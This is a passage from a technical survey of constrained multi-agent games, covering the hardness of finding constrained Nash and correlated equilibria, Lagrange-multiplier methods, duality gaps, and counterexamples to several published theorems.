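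The exact problem is harder with several states and many players. In *ε-Stationary Nash Equilibria in Multi-Player Stochastic Graph Games*, Asadi, Brice and colleagues study games in which players take turns moving along a graph until they reach a final payoff. Deciding whether such a game has a stationary equilibrium with payoffs in a given range is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. If strategies may use unlimited memory, no algorithm can solve the corresponding problem. They also give a five-player example in which some equilibrium probabilities must be doubly exponentially small, too small to write out digit by digit. The approximate version they study is easier but still NP-hard.

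The two meanings of "constrained" are connected, because we can write the conditions for a Nash equilibrium as limits on expected costs. If we add the constraints from the zero-sum construction with $\varepsilon = 0$ to Conitzer and Sandholm's game, and require player 1's expected payoff to be at least 1/2, independent players can satisfy all these limits only if the formula has a satisfying assignment. So feasibility is NP-hard even with two players and one state, if there are enough actions and constraints. With a mediator, the same limits describe coarse correlated equilibria that meet the payoff bound, and a linear program can find one or show that none exists.

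This also makes it hard to check the Slater condition. Suppose we add a third player to the one-state game, with one action for each of these constraints. Each action's cost is the slack in its constraint under the other two players' actions, which is negative when they violate the constraint. The third player's expected cost must be at most 0. The third player has a response with expected cost below 0 exactly when the other two are violating at least one constraint. The Slater condition therefore fails if and only if the first two players can satisfy all the constraints at once, which is NP-hard to decide. Unless P equals NP, no efficient general method can determine whether the standard existence theorem applies to a three-player game.

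## Correlated equilibria under constraints

In matrix games without constraints, computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard, but a linear program can find a correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator recommends actions to the players. When each player has its own constraints, finding even an approximate correlated equilibrium is PPAD-complete, including in games that would be easy without the constraints. When all players share the same constraints, some cases are easy, but it is not known whether the problem is hard in general.

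### Why a mediator helps without constraints

Suppose the mediator draws the joint action $a$ with probability $z(a)$ and tells each player only its own part. Player $i$ has no reason to play $a_i'$ when told to play $a_i$ if

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} z(a_i,a_{-i})\,\big[u_i(a_i',a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i,a_{-i})\big] \le 0.$$

A correlated equilibrium satisfies this condition for every player and every pair of actions. The conditions are linear in $z$ because the possible deviations do not depend on $z$. A linear program can therefore find an equilibrium, or one that maximizes a chosen linear objective. *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026) notes that polynomial-time algorithms also exist for many games with too many players for the full payoff table to be written out.

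*Constrained Correlated Equilibria* (Boufous, El-Azouzi and colleagues, 2023) uses the game of Chicken as an example. Two peaceful players earn 8 each, and two aggressive players earn 0. If only one is aggressive, that player earns 10 and the other earns 3. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, each player earns 6 on average. A mediator can raise this average to about 7.14, the highest equal payoff that the linear conditions allow, by drawing "both peaceful" with probability 3/7 and each of the two outcomes with one aggressive player with probability 2/7.

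### When a deviation must also be feasible

A deviation rule $\phi_i$ specifies the action, possibly random, that player $i$ takes after each recommendation. Let $\phi_i \circ z$ be the distribution of joint actions when player $i$ uses this rule and the others obey the mediator. In a constrained correlated equilibrium, $z$ satisfies all the limits, and $u_i(\phi_i \circ z) \le u_i(z)$ for every player $i$ and every $\phi_i$ that keeps $\phi_i \circ z$ within the limits binding player $i$.

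Each rule must now be either unprofitable or forbidden, and which rules are forbidden depends on the unknown $z$. This either-or condition is not linear, and the set of equilibria need not even be convex. The shared corridor with $\delta = 0.1$ is an example of a non-convex set, with $(1, 0.1)$ and $(0.5, 0.2)$ among its equilibria. If the mediator uses each of these two with probability one half, without telling the players which, the joint probabilities are as follows.

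| | Player 2 enters | Player 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 enters | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Player 1 stays out | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Player 2 earns $0.10 - 0.05 = 0.05$ by obeying. Suppose it instead stays out when told to enter, and enters with probability 2/13 when told to stay out. The chance of a meeting is still $0.65 \cdot 2/13 = 0.1$, but player 2 earns $(0.65 - 0.20) \cdot 2/13 \approx 0.069$. The average of the two equilibria is therefore not an equilibrium, whereas without constraints an average of correlated equilibria always is.

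Without constraints, it is enough to check deviations from one recommendation at a time. Boufous and colleagues show with a constrained version of Chicken that this check can fail under constraints. In their game, player 2 can gain only by changing its response to both recommendations at once. Staying out when told to enter loses money by itself, and entering when told to stay out breaks the limit unless player 2 also stays out when told to enter.

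They also show that any ordinary correlated equilibrium that satisfies the limits is a constrained one. Adding the limits to the usual linear program and checking for a solution is therefore worth trying. In the corridor, the program has no solution, because without a limit player 1 always enters and player 2 follows.

### Which deviations count

Without constraints, allowing random deviation rules makes no difference, because a player's reward is linear in the probabilities of its rule and so some deterministic rule is among the best. With a constraint, there may be a profitable random rule even when every profitable deterministic rule is excluded. Consider the profile $(0.5, 0.12)$ in the corridor with $\delta = 0.1$ and a limit on player 1 alone. Player 1 would gain by entering every time, but this would raise the chance of a meeting to 0.12, which is above the limit. No other deterministic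 rule increases its reward. If player 1 can randomise, it can enter with probability 2/3 when told to stay out, which brings the chance of a meeting to exactly 0.1 and raises its reward from 0.5 to 0.83.

*Finding Correlated Equilibrium of Constrained Markov Game* (Chen, Ma and Zhou, 2022) proves that allowing only deterministic deviations gives a strictly weaker notion of equilibrium in constrained games, so it defines correlated equilibrium with random deviations.

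In a Markov game, a deviation rule can also depend on the past. It is Markovian if it uses only the time, the current state and the current recommendation. Ni and colleagues study finite-horizon games in which the mediator's own policy is Markovian, and prove that three classes of deviations give the same constrained correlated equilibria:

- random rules that may depend on the whole history;
- random Markovian rules;
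- Markovian deterministic rules, one of which the player draws at random before the game and then uses throughout.

If a player deviates, we can treat the current state and recommendation together as the state of a one-player problem, which is a constrained Markov decision process. In such a process, for any history-dependent policy, some Markovian policy has the same state-action frequencies, and so does some random choice among deterministic Markovian policies.

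The equivalence makes it easy to check a given mediator's policy. One can find a player's best permitted deviation by solving a linear program with one unknown for each combination of time, state, recommendation and action. With ten steps, ten states and three actions, the program has 900 unknowns, whereas there are more than $10^{140}$ deterministic Markovian rules.

### Existence under shared constraints

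For shared constraints, Boufous and colleagues state that a matrix game has a constrained correlated equilibrium whenever the set of feasible distributions is closed, bounded and convex. The set must also be non-empty. They use deterministic deviations, so this is the weaker notion of equilibrium.

Ni and colleagues allow random deviations and Markov games, and assume more. Let $\phi_i(1), \dots, \phi_i(K)$ be all of player $i$'s deterministic Markovian rules. For every player $i$ and every feasible joint policy $\pi$ that meets some limit exactly, they require weights $\alpha_k$ that are all strictly positive, add up to 1 and satisfy

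$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k\, C^j(\phi_i(k) \circ \pi) \le \kappa^j \quad \text{for all } j.$$

The player must be able to mix a little of every deterministic rule into its behaviour without violating a constraint. The Slater condition implies this but is much stronger, because it requires the constraints to be satisfied strictly and also applies to infeasible policies. In one example, two players have two actions each, and every pair of actions must have probability at least 1/4. Only the uniform distribution is feasible, so no constraint can hold strictly. But either player can choose uniformly at random without changing this distribution, so the weaker condition holds.

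The proof looks for a fixed point in the set of occupancy measures of feasible joint policies. This set is convex because a mediator can reproduce the average of two joint policies' occupancy measures, which independent players generally cannot do. The players must share the same constraints so that every permitted deviation produces another feasible joint policy.

However, the published proof has two gaps. One is that it relies on a lemma that a player's best permitted reward varies continuously with $\pi$, which the weaker condition does not guarantee. Suppose two players must choose the same one of two actions with probability exactly 1/2, and player 1 earns 1 for choosing action 1 and 0 otherwise. Either player can satisfy the constraint by tossing a fair coin, so the condition holds. If player 2 tosses a fair coin, player 1 may always choose action 1 and earn 1. If player 2's coin is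 even slightly biased and independent of player 1's choice, player 1 must choose each action with probability 1/2 and earns only 1/2 on average. This example doesn't refute the theorem, because the game has an equilibrium whatever the rewards. In that equilibrium, player 1 tosses a fair coin and player 2 always plays the same best action against it. Player 1 can't deviate because the fair coin is the only permitted choice when player 2 always plays the same action.

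The other gap is in the fixed-point map, which takes a union over the players. A union of convex sets need not be convex, so Kakutani's theorem does not apply. Even if the map had a fixed point, that would show only that at least one player has no profitable deviation.

Both gaps close under a stronger condition that is still weaker than Slater's. The condition is that some joint policy is feasible and that, from every feasible joint policy, each player has a deviation that satisfies all the limits strictly. The mixing argument for Nash equilibria then gives continuity. In a matrix game, we can replace the union with an average by mapping $z$ to $\frac1n \sum_i \phi_i \circ z$, where each $\phi_i$ is a best permitted deviation from $z$. Kakutani's theorem gives a $z$ that equals this average.

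It remains to show that $\phi_i \circ z = z$ for every player, since then no player gains by deviating. Applying the averaged change many times amounts to applying one player's rule, chosen at random, each time. The rules act on different players' actions, so the result depends only on how many times each rule is used. After many rounds, one extra use of player 1's rule hardly changes the distribution of these counts. Since the averaged change leaves $z$ unchanged, player 1's rule must too, and the same holds for the other players. In a finite-horizon Markov game where play can reach every state at every step under all policies, the argument works one step at a time.

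Neither condition is necessary. Both fail at the mediator's equilibrium given earlier for rock–paper–scissors, where draws must occur at least 40% of the time, because any departure from a recommendation makes draws too rare.

### Individual constraints and PPAD-completeness

*Constrained Phi-Equilibria* (Martino Bernasconi and others, 2023) showed that finding the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard in games with constraints, but left open whether finding an arbitrary equilibrium is hard. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2025) proves that this second problem is PPAD-complete. In generalised games, a player's permitted strategies depend on what the others do.

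They study one-shot games with individual constraints and allow two kinds of error. Each cost may be as high as $\nu$, and a player may gain up to $\varepsilon$ by a deviation that keeps its own costs at most $\nu$. They assume that every player always has a deviation with costs at most 0.

The tolerance $\nu$ supplies the room to spare that the assumption does not provide. Without it, an equilibrium may not exist. For example, the corridor with $\delta = 0$ and a limit on player 1 alone satisfies the assumption, since player 1 can always stay out. The earlier argument that it has no equilibrium still applies with a mediator, because the mediator could only send player 2 into an empty corridor.

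Bernasconi and colleagues show that the problem is in PPAD by restricting the search to players who randomise independently. Applying a deviation rule to independent play only gives the player another independent strategy, so an approximate constrained Nash equilibrium is enough. They find one by translating the game into a problem that earlier work had placed in PPAD. Their proof therefore also places the constrained Nash problem in PPAD for one-state games with this tolerance.

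The harder half is to show that the problem remains hard even with a mediator. The constraints used earlier to make zero-sum games hard do not work here, because a linear program solves those games once the players can correlate. The new proof is based on a game in which two players have the same list of actions and opposite payoffs, $-B$ for player 1 and $B$ for player 2. Player 1's constraints require it to use each action exactly as often as player 2 does, while player 2 has no constraints. Both players then have the same distribution of actions, which we call $h$.

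Player 1 may ignore the mediator and draw its action independently from $h$. Player 2 may ignore the mediator and use any distribution $y$. At an equilibrium, neither gains, so

$$-B(z) \ge -h^\top B h \quad\text{and}\quad B(z) \ge h^\top B y.$$

Adding these inequalities cancels $B(z)$, the only term that depends on how the mediator correlates the actions, and leaves $h^\top B h \ge h^\top B y$ for every $y$, so $h$ is a best response to itself. Finding such an $h$ for a general matrix $B$ is PPAD-hard. In a zero-sum game, anything one player gains from the mediator's coordination is the other player's loss, and combining this with the constraint recovers a Nash equilibrium.

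The full proof starts from a polymatrix game, in which $n$ players sit on a network and each uses one strategy against all its neighbours. It has four steps:

1. Each player $i$ becomes a left copy and a right copy with the same $k$ actions. If $i$ and $j$ are neighbours, the left copy of each plays the right copy of the other.
2. Right copies receive the original payoffs, and left copies receive the negative of what their opponents get. The two teams' payoffs therefore add up to zero.
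3. Each left copy has $2k$ costs, two per action. They force its probability of each action to be within $\nu$ of the right copy's. Right copies have no costs.
4. Let $h_i$ be the distribution of right copy $i$'s actions. Adding the equilibrium conditions as before, with left copies deviating to the $h_i$, shows that no original player can gain more than $n(\nu k d + 2\varepsilon')$ by leaving $h$. Here $\varepsilon'$ is the error in the new game and $d$ is the largest number of neighbours.

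Setting $\varepsilon' = \varepsilon/(4n)$ and $\nu = \varepsilon/(2nkd)$ makes this bound equal to $\varepsilon$. Approximating an equilibrium of a polymatrix game is PPAD-hard for some constant $\varepsilon$, even with two actions and three neighbours per player. In that case, each left copy has four costs and $\nu = \varepsilon/(12n)$. Both tolerances shrink only in proportion to $1/n$, so the problem is hard even without extreme precision.

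The players in this proof use only deviations that ignore the recommendation, so coarse correlated equilibria (which Jaśkiewicz and Nowak call weak correlated equilibria) are just as hard to find. Without the costs, a linear program would solve the two-team game, so the constraints cause all the hardness.

The 2023 paper gives an algorithm that takes about $k^{\log k}$ steps when the number of players is fixed and $\varepsilon$ is constant. Bernasconi and colleagues show that if End-of-the-Line takes nearly exponential time, no algorithm can do much better when $\nu$ shrinks polynomially in $k$.

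### The 2022 algorithm

Chen, Ma and Zhou reported a polynomial-time method for finite-horizon Markov games with individual constraints. The method assigns each player a Lagrange multiplier for each constraint, which turns the game into an unconstrained one. In each round, an existing algorithm finds an approximate correlated equilibrium of this unconstrained game. The multipliers then rise for constraints that the equilibrium violates and fall for the others. After $T$ rounds, the method outputs the policy of one round chosen at random. Their theorem bounds both the expected gain from deviating and the expected violation by a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, plus a term for the error in solving the unconstrained games.

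Differences in definitions do not reconcile this with PPAD-completeness:

- **Deviations.** The method is supposed to withstand all random history-dependent deviations, which include those in the hardness proof.
- **Constraints.** Their written definition permits only deviations that respect every player's limits. The theorem, however, measures gains from deviations that respect the deviating player's own limits, as Bernasconi and colleagues do.
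- **Slack.** They assume the Slater condition. The hard games satisfy it with limits of $\nu/2$, because each left copy can match its right copy exactly. The number of rounds grows only polynomially as this margin shrinks.
- **The unconstrained solver.** The method needs correlated equilibria of ordinary finite-horizon games, where the mediator reveals recommendations as play reaches each state. Efficient algorithms for this exist. (The problem is harder if players see all their recommendations in advance. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games*, give an efficient approximation algorithm for a fixed number of players.)

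The theorem, which would imply that randomised algorithms can solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time, fails even with one player and one step. Suppose the player earns 1 for going and 0 for waiting, and must wait with probability at least 1/2. The Lagrange multiplier acts as a bonus for waiting. While the bonus is below 1, the best policy is to always go, so the bonus rises. Once it is above 1, the best policy is to always wait, so the bonus falls. The method ends up alternating between the two policies. However many rounds are run, a randomly chosen round has about a 50% chance of using the policy that never waits, which violates the constraint.

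With one player, mixing all the rounds solves the problem and here gives the optimal fair coin. With several players, the mixture satisfies the limits up to an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, provided the Lagrange multipliers can grow large enough. No player can gain much by a deviation that would satisfy its limits in every round. But a constrained correlated equilibrium must also withstand deviations that exceed a limit in some rounds and make up for it in others. Player 2 gained this way in the averaged corridor equilibria. The method can therefore compute a weaker kind of equilibrium in polynomial time, which does not conflict with the hardness result.

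### Do shared constraints remove the hardness?

Ni and colleagues list this as an open question, and there seems to be no published answer. The proof of Bernasconi and colleagues does not apply here, because it needs right copies that can deviate freely. If the right copies also had to keep their probabilities close to those of the left copies, the hard games would become trivial to solve. When both copies of each player always choose the same fixed action, any permitted deviation moves a probability of at most $\nu$ and gains at most $d\nu = \varepsilon/(2nk)$, which is within the allowed error $\varepsilon'$ when $k \ge 2$.

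If all players have the same reward, a linear program can find a constrained correlated equilibrium. It maximises the shared reward over the occupancy measures of feasible joint policies. Any permitted deviation leads to another feasible joint policy, so no player can gain by deviating. The same maximisation is NP-hard if players must randomise independently.

A constrained correlated equilibrium is also easy to compute when the players share a single constraint and the Slater condition holds, even if their rewards differ. The method subtracts $\lambda$ times the shared cost from every player's reward and computes a correlated equilibrium of the resulting unconstrained game. If the equilibrium at $\lambda = 0$ satisfies the limit, it is already a constrained equilibrium. Otherwise, let $R$ be the largest possible change in a player's reward and $\xi$ the margin in the Slater condition. For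 $\lambda \ge R/\xi$, every correlated equilibrium of the modified game satisfies the limit, because otherwise a player could gain by switching to its slack deviation. Bisection between 0 and $R/\xi$ then gives two nearly equal values of $\lambda$, one with an equilibrium whose shared cost is above the limit and one with an equilibrium whose shared cost is at or below it.

The mediator then mixes these two equilibria so that the expected cost exactly equals the limit. The mixture is still an approximate equilibrium of the priced game. Because a permitted deviation cannot raise the cost, any gain in reward would also be a gain in the priced game, apart from a small error. In a finite-horizon Markov game, the mediator can announce at the start which of the two equilibria it will use.

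This sometimes works without the Slater condition. For example, rock–paper–scissors might be constrained to end in a draw at least 40% of the time. If both players get a bonus of 1 for a draw, then "both always play rock" and "both choose each move with equal probability" are equilibria. Playing the first with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.9 gives exactly 40% draws.

With many shared constraints, one has to find many Lagrange multipliers at once, so bisection no longer works. Finding them is itself a fixed-point problem whose dimension grows with the number of constraints.

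## Why Lagrange multipliers work for one agent and can fail for several

A common way to handle a constraint is to replace it with a fixed penalty, called a Lagrange multiplier, for each unit of the constrained quantity. With a single agent, the right multiplier gives exactly the best reward possible within the limits. With several agents who randomise independently, even the best multiplier can indicate a reward that no stationary policies within the limits achieve, and the resulting policies may break the limits. The method works better if the agents keep switching policies as the multiplier changes.

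### Charging for costs

Suppose the players share one constraint, $C(\pi) \le \kappa$. In the Lagrangian game with price $\lambda \ge 0$, player $i$'s payoff is

$$V_i(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(C(\pi) - \kappa\big).$$

This is a Markov game without constraints, in which each step's reward is $r_i - \lambda c$ plus a constant. The method starts from some price $\lambda_0$ and repeats three steps:

1. Solve the Lagrangian game at the current price $\lambda_k$, which gives a profile $\pi^k$.
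2. Compute or estimate the cost $C(\pi^k)$.
3. Set $\lambda_{k+1} = \max\{0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(C(\pi^k) - \kappa)\}$, where $\eta$ is the step size.

Each constraint has its own Lagrange multiplier, which rises when the players exceed that constraint's limit and falls when they are below it.

The main advantage is that step 1 can use any solver for unconstrained games. *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies this idea to cooperating agents. For given multipliers, it treats the team as one agent facing an ordinary decision problem with a modified cost, then adjusts the multipliers. The method also preserves potentials. Alatur and colleagues prove that if $\Phi$ is a potential for the original game, then $\Phi - \lambda C$ is a potential for the Lagrangian game.

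### Why one agent has no duality gap

Let $P^*$ be the best reward a single agent can earn within its limit, and let

$$d(\lambda) = \max_\pi \big[V(\pi) - \lambda\,(C(\pi) - \kappa)\big].$$

The multiplier term is nonnegative for any policy within the limit, so $d(\lambda)$ is at least $P^*$ for every $\lambda \ge 0$. The lowest of these upper bounds is $D^* = \min_{\lambda \ge 0} d(\lambda)$, and the duality gap is $D^* - P^*$.

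We can plot each policy as a point, with its cost on the horizontal axis and its reward on the vertical axis. For a given $\lambda$, the lowest line of slope $\lambda$ with no point above it has height $d(\lambda)$ at cost $\kappa$. The best slope makes this height as small as possible. If the points form a convex set, the resulting line touches the set at $\kappa$ and the gap is zero. If the set has a dent at $\kappa$, the line passes over the dent and leaves a gap.

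For one agent the set is convex, because the occupancy measures form a convex set, and cost and reward are linear in them. This is the duality theorem for linear programs, and it doesn't need a Slater condition. Slack in the constraint has a different role, which is to keep the price from becoming too large. If some policy $\bar\pi$ has a cost $\xi$ below the limit, then $P^* = d(\lambda^*) \ge V(\bar\pi) + \lambda^*\xi$ at the best price $\lambda^*$, and so

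$$\lambda^* \le \frac{P^* - V(\bar\pi)}{\xi}.$$

In the Left–Right example from the first section, always staying earns 2/9 and satisfies the constraint with a margin of 2/9, while the optimum is 2/3. The bound is therefore (2/3 − 2/9) / (2/9) = 2, which equals the multiplier found there.

Near this multiplier value, the method switches between "always move", which exceeds the limit by 1/6, and "always stay", which is 2/9 below it. To meet the limit exactly on average, it has to use "always move" in 4/7 of the rounds. Averaging the occupancy measures with these weights gives $x = y = z = \tfrac13$, which is the optimal coin toss. Averaging the action probabilities instead gives a policy that moves with probability 4/7, which breaks the limit. Alatur and colleagues average the occupancy measures in one of their single-agent solvers.

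### The price in the corridor

In the corridor with a limit on player 1 alone, only player 1 pays the price. Up to a constant, its payoff is $x_1(1 - \lambda x_2)$, while player 2 still earns $(2x_1 - 1)x_2$. If $\lambda > 1$, the Lagrangian game has exactly one equilibrium,

$$x_1 = \tfrac12, \qquad x_2 = \frac1\lambda,$$

with a meeting probability of $1/(2\lambda)$. For $0 < \delta < \tfrac12$, this equals the limit when $\lambda = 1/(2\delta)$, the penalty mentioned earlier. The price is 5 for $\delta = 0.1$ and 500 for $\delta = 0.001$.

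The Slater bound gives the same number. Player 1 earns $\tfrac12$ in equilibrium and 0 by staying out, and staying out satisfies the constraint with a margin of $\delta$, so the bound is $\tfrac12/\delta$. At $\delta = 0$, the constrained game has no equilibrium and no finite multiplier works.

The last policy converges to the constrained equilibrium in this game because the equilibrium of the Lagrangian game changes smoothly with the multiplier, but convergence can be very slow. With exact costs, a step size of 1 and an initial multiplier of 0, the multiplier takes about 70 rounds to reach 90% of its final value for $\delta = 0.1$, and about 700,000 rounds for $\delta = 0.001$. Player 1 exceeds its limit throughout these rounds.

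If the players share the constraint, the multiplier penalizes both of them and the outcome is different. When the multiplier is below 1, both always enter. When it is above 1, player 1 always enters and player 2 stays out. The multiplier therefore stays near 1 however small $\delta$ is, and the players meet in a fraction $\delta$ of the rounds. Their average payoffs are the same as in the stationary equilibrium $(1,\delta)$. A common multiplier cannot lead to the other equilibria of the shared corridor, because those require a multiplier of $1/x_2$ for player 1, which is above 1, and $2 - 1/x_1$ for player 2, which is below 1.

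### A two-player game with a gap

Alatur and colleagues give a one-state game in which even the best price fails. Both players receive the same reward:

| | Player 2 chooses 1 | Player 2 chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Player 1 chooses 2 | 2 | 4 |

The cost is 1 if both choose action 2 and 0 otherwise, and the expected cost may not exceed $\tfrac12$. If the players choose action 2 with probabilities $p$ and $q$, their reward is $3 - p - q + 3pq$ and their cost is $pq$. The best they can do within the limit is $p = q = 1/\sqrt2$, which earns

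$$P^* = 4.5 - \sqrt2 \approx 3.09.$$

The payoff in the Lagrangian game is linear in each player's probability, so for each $\lambda$ some pair of pure actions is optimal. The payoff is $3 + \lambda/2$ if both players choose action 1 and $4 - \lambda/2$ if both choose action 2. The larger of the two is smallest at $\lambda = 1$, where both equal 3.5. So $D^* = 3.5$, and the gap is about 0.41.

A mediator could earn the team the full 3.5 by tossing a fair coin and telling both players to choose action 1 on heads and action 2 on tails. For any team and a fixed $\lambda$, the players face a single unconstrained decision problem, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. Independent players can follow that policy, so $d(\lambda)$ is the same with or without a mediator. With a mediator, the team acts as a single agent, so there is no duality gap. The dual value $D^*$ is therefore what the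 team could earn with a mediator, and the gap without one equals what the team loses by randomising independently. Alatur and colleagues explain the failure in the same way. The zero gap that Chen and colleagues proved in 2022 is also a result about correlated play.

At $\lambda = 1$, solving the Lagrangian game can give either pure pair. If both agents choose action 1, they are at a constrained equilibrium with a reward of 3, but if both choose action 2, they incur the cost every time. Similarly, in a larger experiment by Alatur and colleagues, two agents cross a four-by-four grid and must keep their expected number of collisions below 0.1, but one solution of the dual problem has a collision in every run.

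Even when the duality gap is zero, a feasible solution of the Lagrangian game may not be an equilibrium of the constrained game. Alatur and colleagues change the two rewards of 2 to 3, so that the reward becomes $3 + pq$ and both $P^*$ and $D^*$ equal 3.5. With a multiplier of 1, the $pq$ terms cancel and every profile solves the Lagrangian game. One such profile, $p = q = \tfrac12$, is feasible and earns 3.25. It is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise the reward to 3.5 by always choosing action 2, without exceeding the cost limit.

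### A conflicting claim

Feng, Dorothy and Fu state in *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint* (AAAI 2025) that such games have no duality gap if the Slater condition holds. Their games are discounted and have an infinite horizon, while those of Alatur and colleagues have a finite one.

These differences in assumptions do not reconcile the two claims. In the game with the gap, either player can bring the cost down to 0 by choosing action 1, whatever the other does, so even the strong Slater condition holds. Repeating the game forever with discounting only multiplies the rewards and costs of stationary policies by a common factor. The game is therefore a counterexample to the theorem of Feng and colleagues, whose definition of a Nash equilibrium requires independent policies. Their proof assumes that the distributions over states and actions that policies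 can produce form a convex set, which is true with a mediator but not for independent players. There is thus no gap for a team with a mediator, but there can be one for independent players, as the counterexample of Alatur and colleagues shows.

Feng and colleagues also adapt the 2022 algorithm for correlated equilibria. Their version finds an approximate Nash equilibrium of the Lagrangian game in each round, then outputs the policy from a randomly drawn round, and the draw can favour later rounds. Their theorem states a similar guarantee, which fails for the same reason. In the game with the gap, a solver that always returns the team's best profile eventually alternates between the two pure pairs, so the expected excess over the limit stays near $\tfrac14$ however many rounds are run. The error is that the proof compares the actual multipliers with one fixed alternative but later lets that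 alternative vary from round to round.

Their test for the Slater condition is more useful. For each player, it treats all the others as a single opponent who tries to maximise the shared cost, and solves the resulting zero-sum game. If the player can keep the cost below the limit in that game, the player has the slack the condition requires. The test is exact for two players, up to the solver's accuracy. With three or more, it can miss games that satisfy the condition, because the combined opponent can correlate its actions and the real opponents cannot. This is consistent with the earlier result that checking the condition is NP-hard for three players.

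### Last, average or switching policy

After many rounds, the designers have a long list of policies and must decide what the agents should use. In the game with the gap, when the solver returns the team's best profile, the options compare as follows.

| What the agents use | Reward | Cost (limit 0.5) | Constrained equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last policy, if the price was just below 1 | 4 | 1 | No, over the limit |
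| Last policy, if the price was just above 1 | 3 | 0 | Yes |
| Each player's average policy | 2.75 | 0.25 | No |
| Both policies in alternation | 3.5 on average | 0.5 on average | Yes, for long-run averages |
| Best independent stationary policies | 3.09 | 0.5 | Yes |

The last policy depends on when the method stops. Averaging each player's policy separately has each player choose between two actions independently with equal probability, so the players mismatch half the time. If they instead alternate between the two pure pairs, they reach the mediator's value of 3.5 without a mediator. Both players can see the clock and switch at the same moment, so they don't need a shared coin flip to coordinate.

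### Equilibria that switch over time

Switching can also help when players have different rewards. The general method for shared constraints uses long-run averages and divides time into epochs. At the start of each epoch, the players find a stationary Nash equilibrium of the Lagrangian game for the current multiplier. They play it for that epoch, then adjust the multiplier by the observed excess cost. The resulting policy is nonstationary because the action probabilities in each state also depend on time.

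If the Slater condition holds and the average cost in an epoch is an unbiased estimate of the policy's long-run cost, the costs that actually occur meet the limit in the long run with probability 1. Each epoch changes the multiplier by at least $\eta$ times the excess over the limit, so after $K$ epochs the average excess is at most $(\lambda_K - \lambda_0)/(\eta K)$, which vanishes unless the multiplier keeps growing. The Slater condition prevents such growth because, as with correlated equilibria, no equilibrium of the Lagrangian game exceeds the limit once the multiplier is high enough, and the multiplier then tends to fall.

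The equilibrium property has a similar explanation. Suppose player $i$ deviates to policies $\sigma^k$ that stay within the limit in every epoch. Since $\pi^k$ is an equilibrium of the Lagrangian game,

$$V_i(\sigma^k, \pi_{-i}^k) - V_i(\pi^k) \le \lambda_k\,\big(\kappa - C(\pi^k)\big).$$

The multiplier's update rule keeps the long-run average of the right-hand side at or below $\eta B^2/2$, where $B$ bounds the size of $c - \kappa$ in a single step, so a smaller step size $\eta$ leaves less to gain.

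The published theorem is too strong because it states this bound for all deviations that meet the limit on average. A player can also gain by varying its policy between epochs while still meeting the limit on average. In the corridor with a limit of 0.1 on player 1 alone and a very large step size of 320/3, the multiplier can alternate between 4 and 20/3. Player 2 then alternates between entering with probability 0.25 and 0.15, while player 1 always enters with probability 0.5. If player 1 instead enters with probability 0.2 when player 2's probability is 0.25, and with probability 1 when it is 0.15, the average chance of a meeting is still 0.1, but player 1's average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

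Small steps reduce this problem but do not remove it, because noise in the observed costs keeps the price fluctuating. With a shared constraint, the gain from timing can be of order $\sqrt\eta$, which is larger than $\eta B^2/2$ when $\eta$ is small. This happens, for example, in the shared corridor with $\delta = 0.1$ if player 2's reward is $(20x_1 - 7.5)\,x_2$ and each epoch lasts one step.

### What each epoch requires

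The method assumes that the players have an oracle for stationary Nash equilibria of unconstrained Markov games. Finding these equilibria is PPAD-hard in general, so Lagrange multipliers remove the constraints but not the main computational difficulty. If there are several equilibria, all players must also choose the same one.

The Lagrangian game is easier to solve when it has special structure. Team games remain team games and potential games remain potential games, but zero-sum games do not remain zero-sum if both players are penalized for the same cost. Any two-player game with payoffs $A$ and $B$ can arise in this way. If player 1's reward in the zero-sum game is $(A-B)/2$ and both players have a multiplier of 1 on the cost $-(A+B)/2$, their payoffs in the Lagrangian game are $A$ and $B$. For two-player zero-sum games in which each player controls its own state, *Provably Efficient Generalized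 Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe MARL* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) still gives a Lagrangian learning method whose regret and total constraint violation both grow more slowly than the number of episodes.

### Separate prices for individual constraints

*The Lagrangian Method for Solving Locally Constrained Markov Games* extends the switching method to individual constraints. Each agent has its own multipliers and updates them from its own observations, although its costs may depend on what everyone does. This avoids penalizing a player for a constraint that binds only someone else. In the corridor, it replaces a multiplier near 1 for both players with a multiplier of $1/(2\delta)$ for player 1 alone. The agents still have to solve the Lagrangian game together, since each agent's equilibrium policy depends on the others' multipliers.

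This dependence gives players an incentive to manipulate the prices. The equilibrium guarantee holds the other players' sequence of policies fixed, but deployed agents would react to the price. In the corridor with $\delta = 0.1$, suppose player 2 follows the method and always enters with probability $1/\lambda$. If player 1 ignores the method and always enters, its excess costs raise the price to 10. Player 2 then enters with probability only 0.1, so player 1 meets its limit in the long run and earns 1 instead of $\tfrac12$. Player 1 would have broken its limit by always entering if player 2 had kept to the original sequence, in which it enters with probability 0.2.

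After deployment, the agents therefore have to keep recording costs, updating multipliers and switching policies together for as long as the system runs. If the designers freeze the policies, the agents are left with the last one, which may exceed the limit at every step from then on. Even if the agents keep switching, the limit holds only for the long-run average. In the game with the gap, the cost occurs at every step of every other epoch, so if it represented a collision, half of all epochs would have a collision at every step.

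## Classes of games with provably convergent algorithms

Finding a constrained equilibrium is hard in general, but some classes of games have structure that an algorithm can use. In a potential game, one function rises whenever a player gains by changing its own policy, so players who improve one after another cannot cycle as they do in the corridor. When each player controls its own state, the flow equations in its linear program do not depend on what the others do. Most methods for these classes still need either a starting profile that meets the limits, which is NP-hard to find in general, or a guaranteed amount of slack.

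### Taking turns in potential games

Alatur and colleagues study potential games with shared constraints and a horizon of $H$ steps. Their method, coordinate ascent, starts from a feasible profile and repeats three steps:

1. Each player computes a permitted response to the others' current policies that comes within $\varepsilon/2$ of the best one. This is a constrained Markov decision process, so a linear program can solve it.
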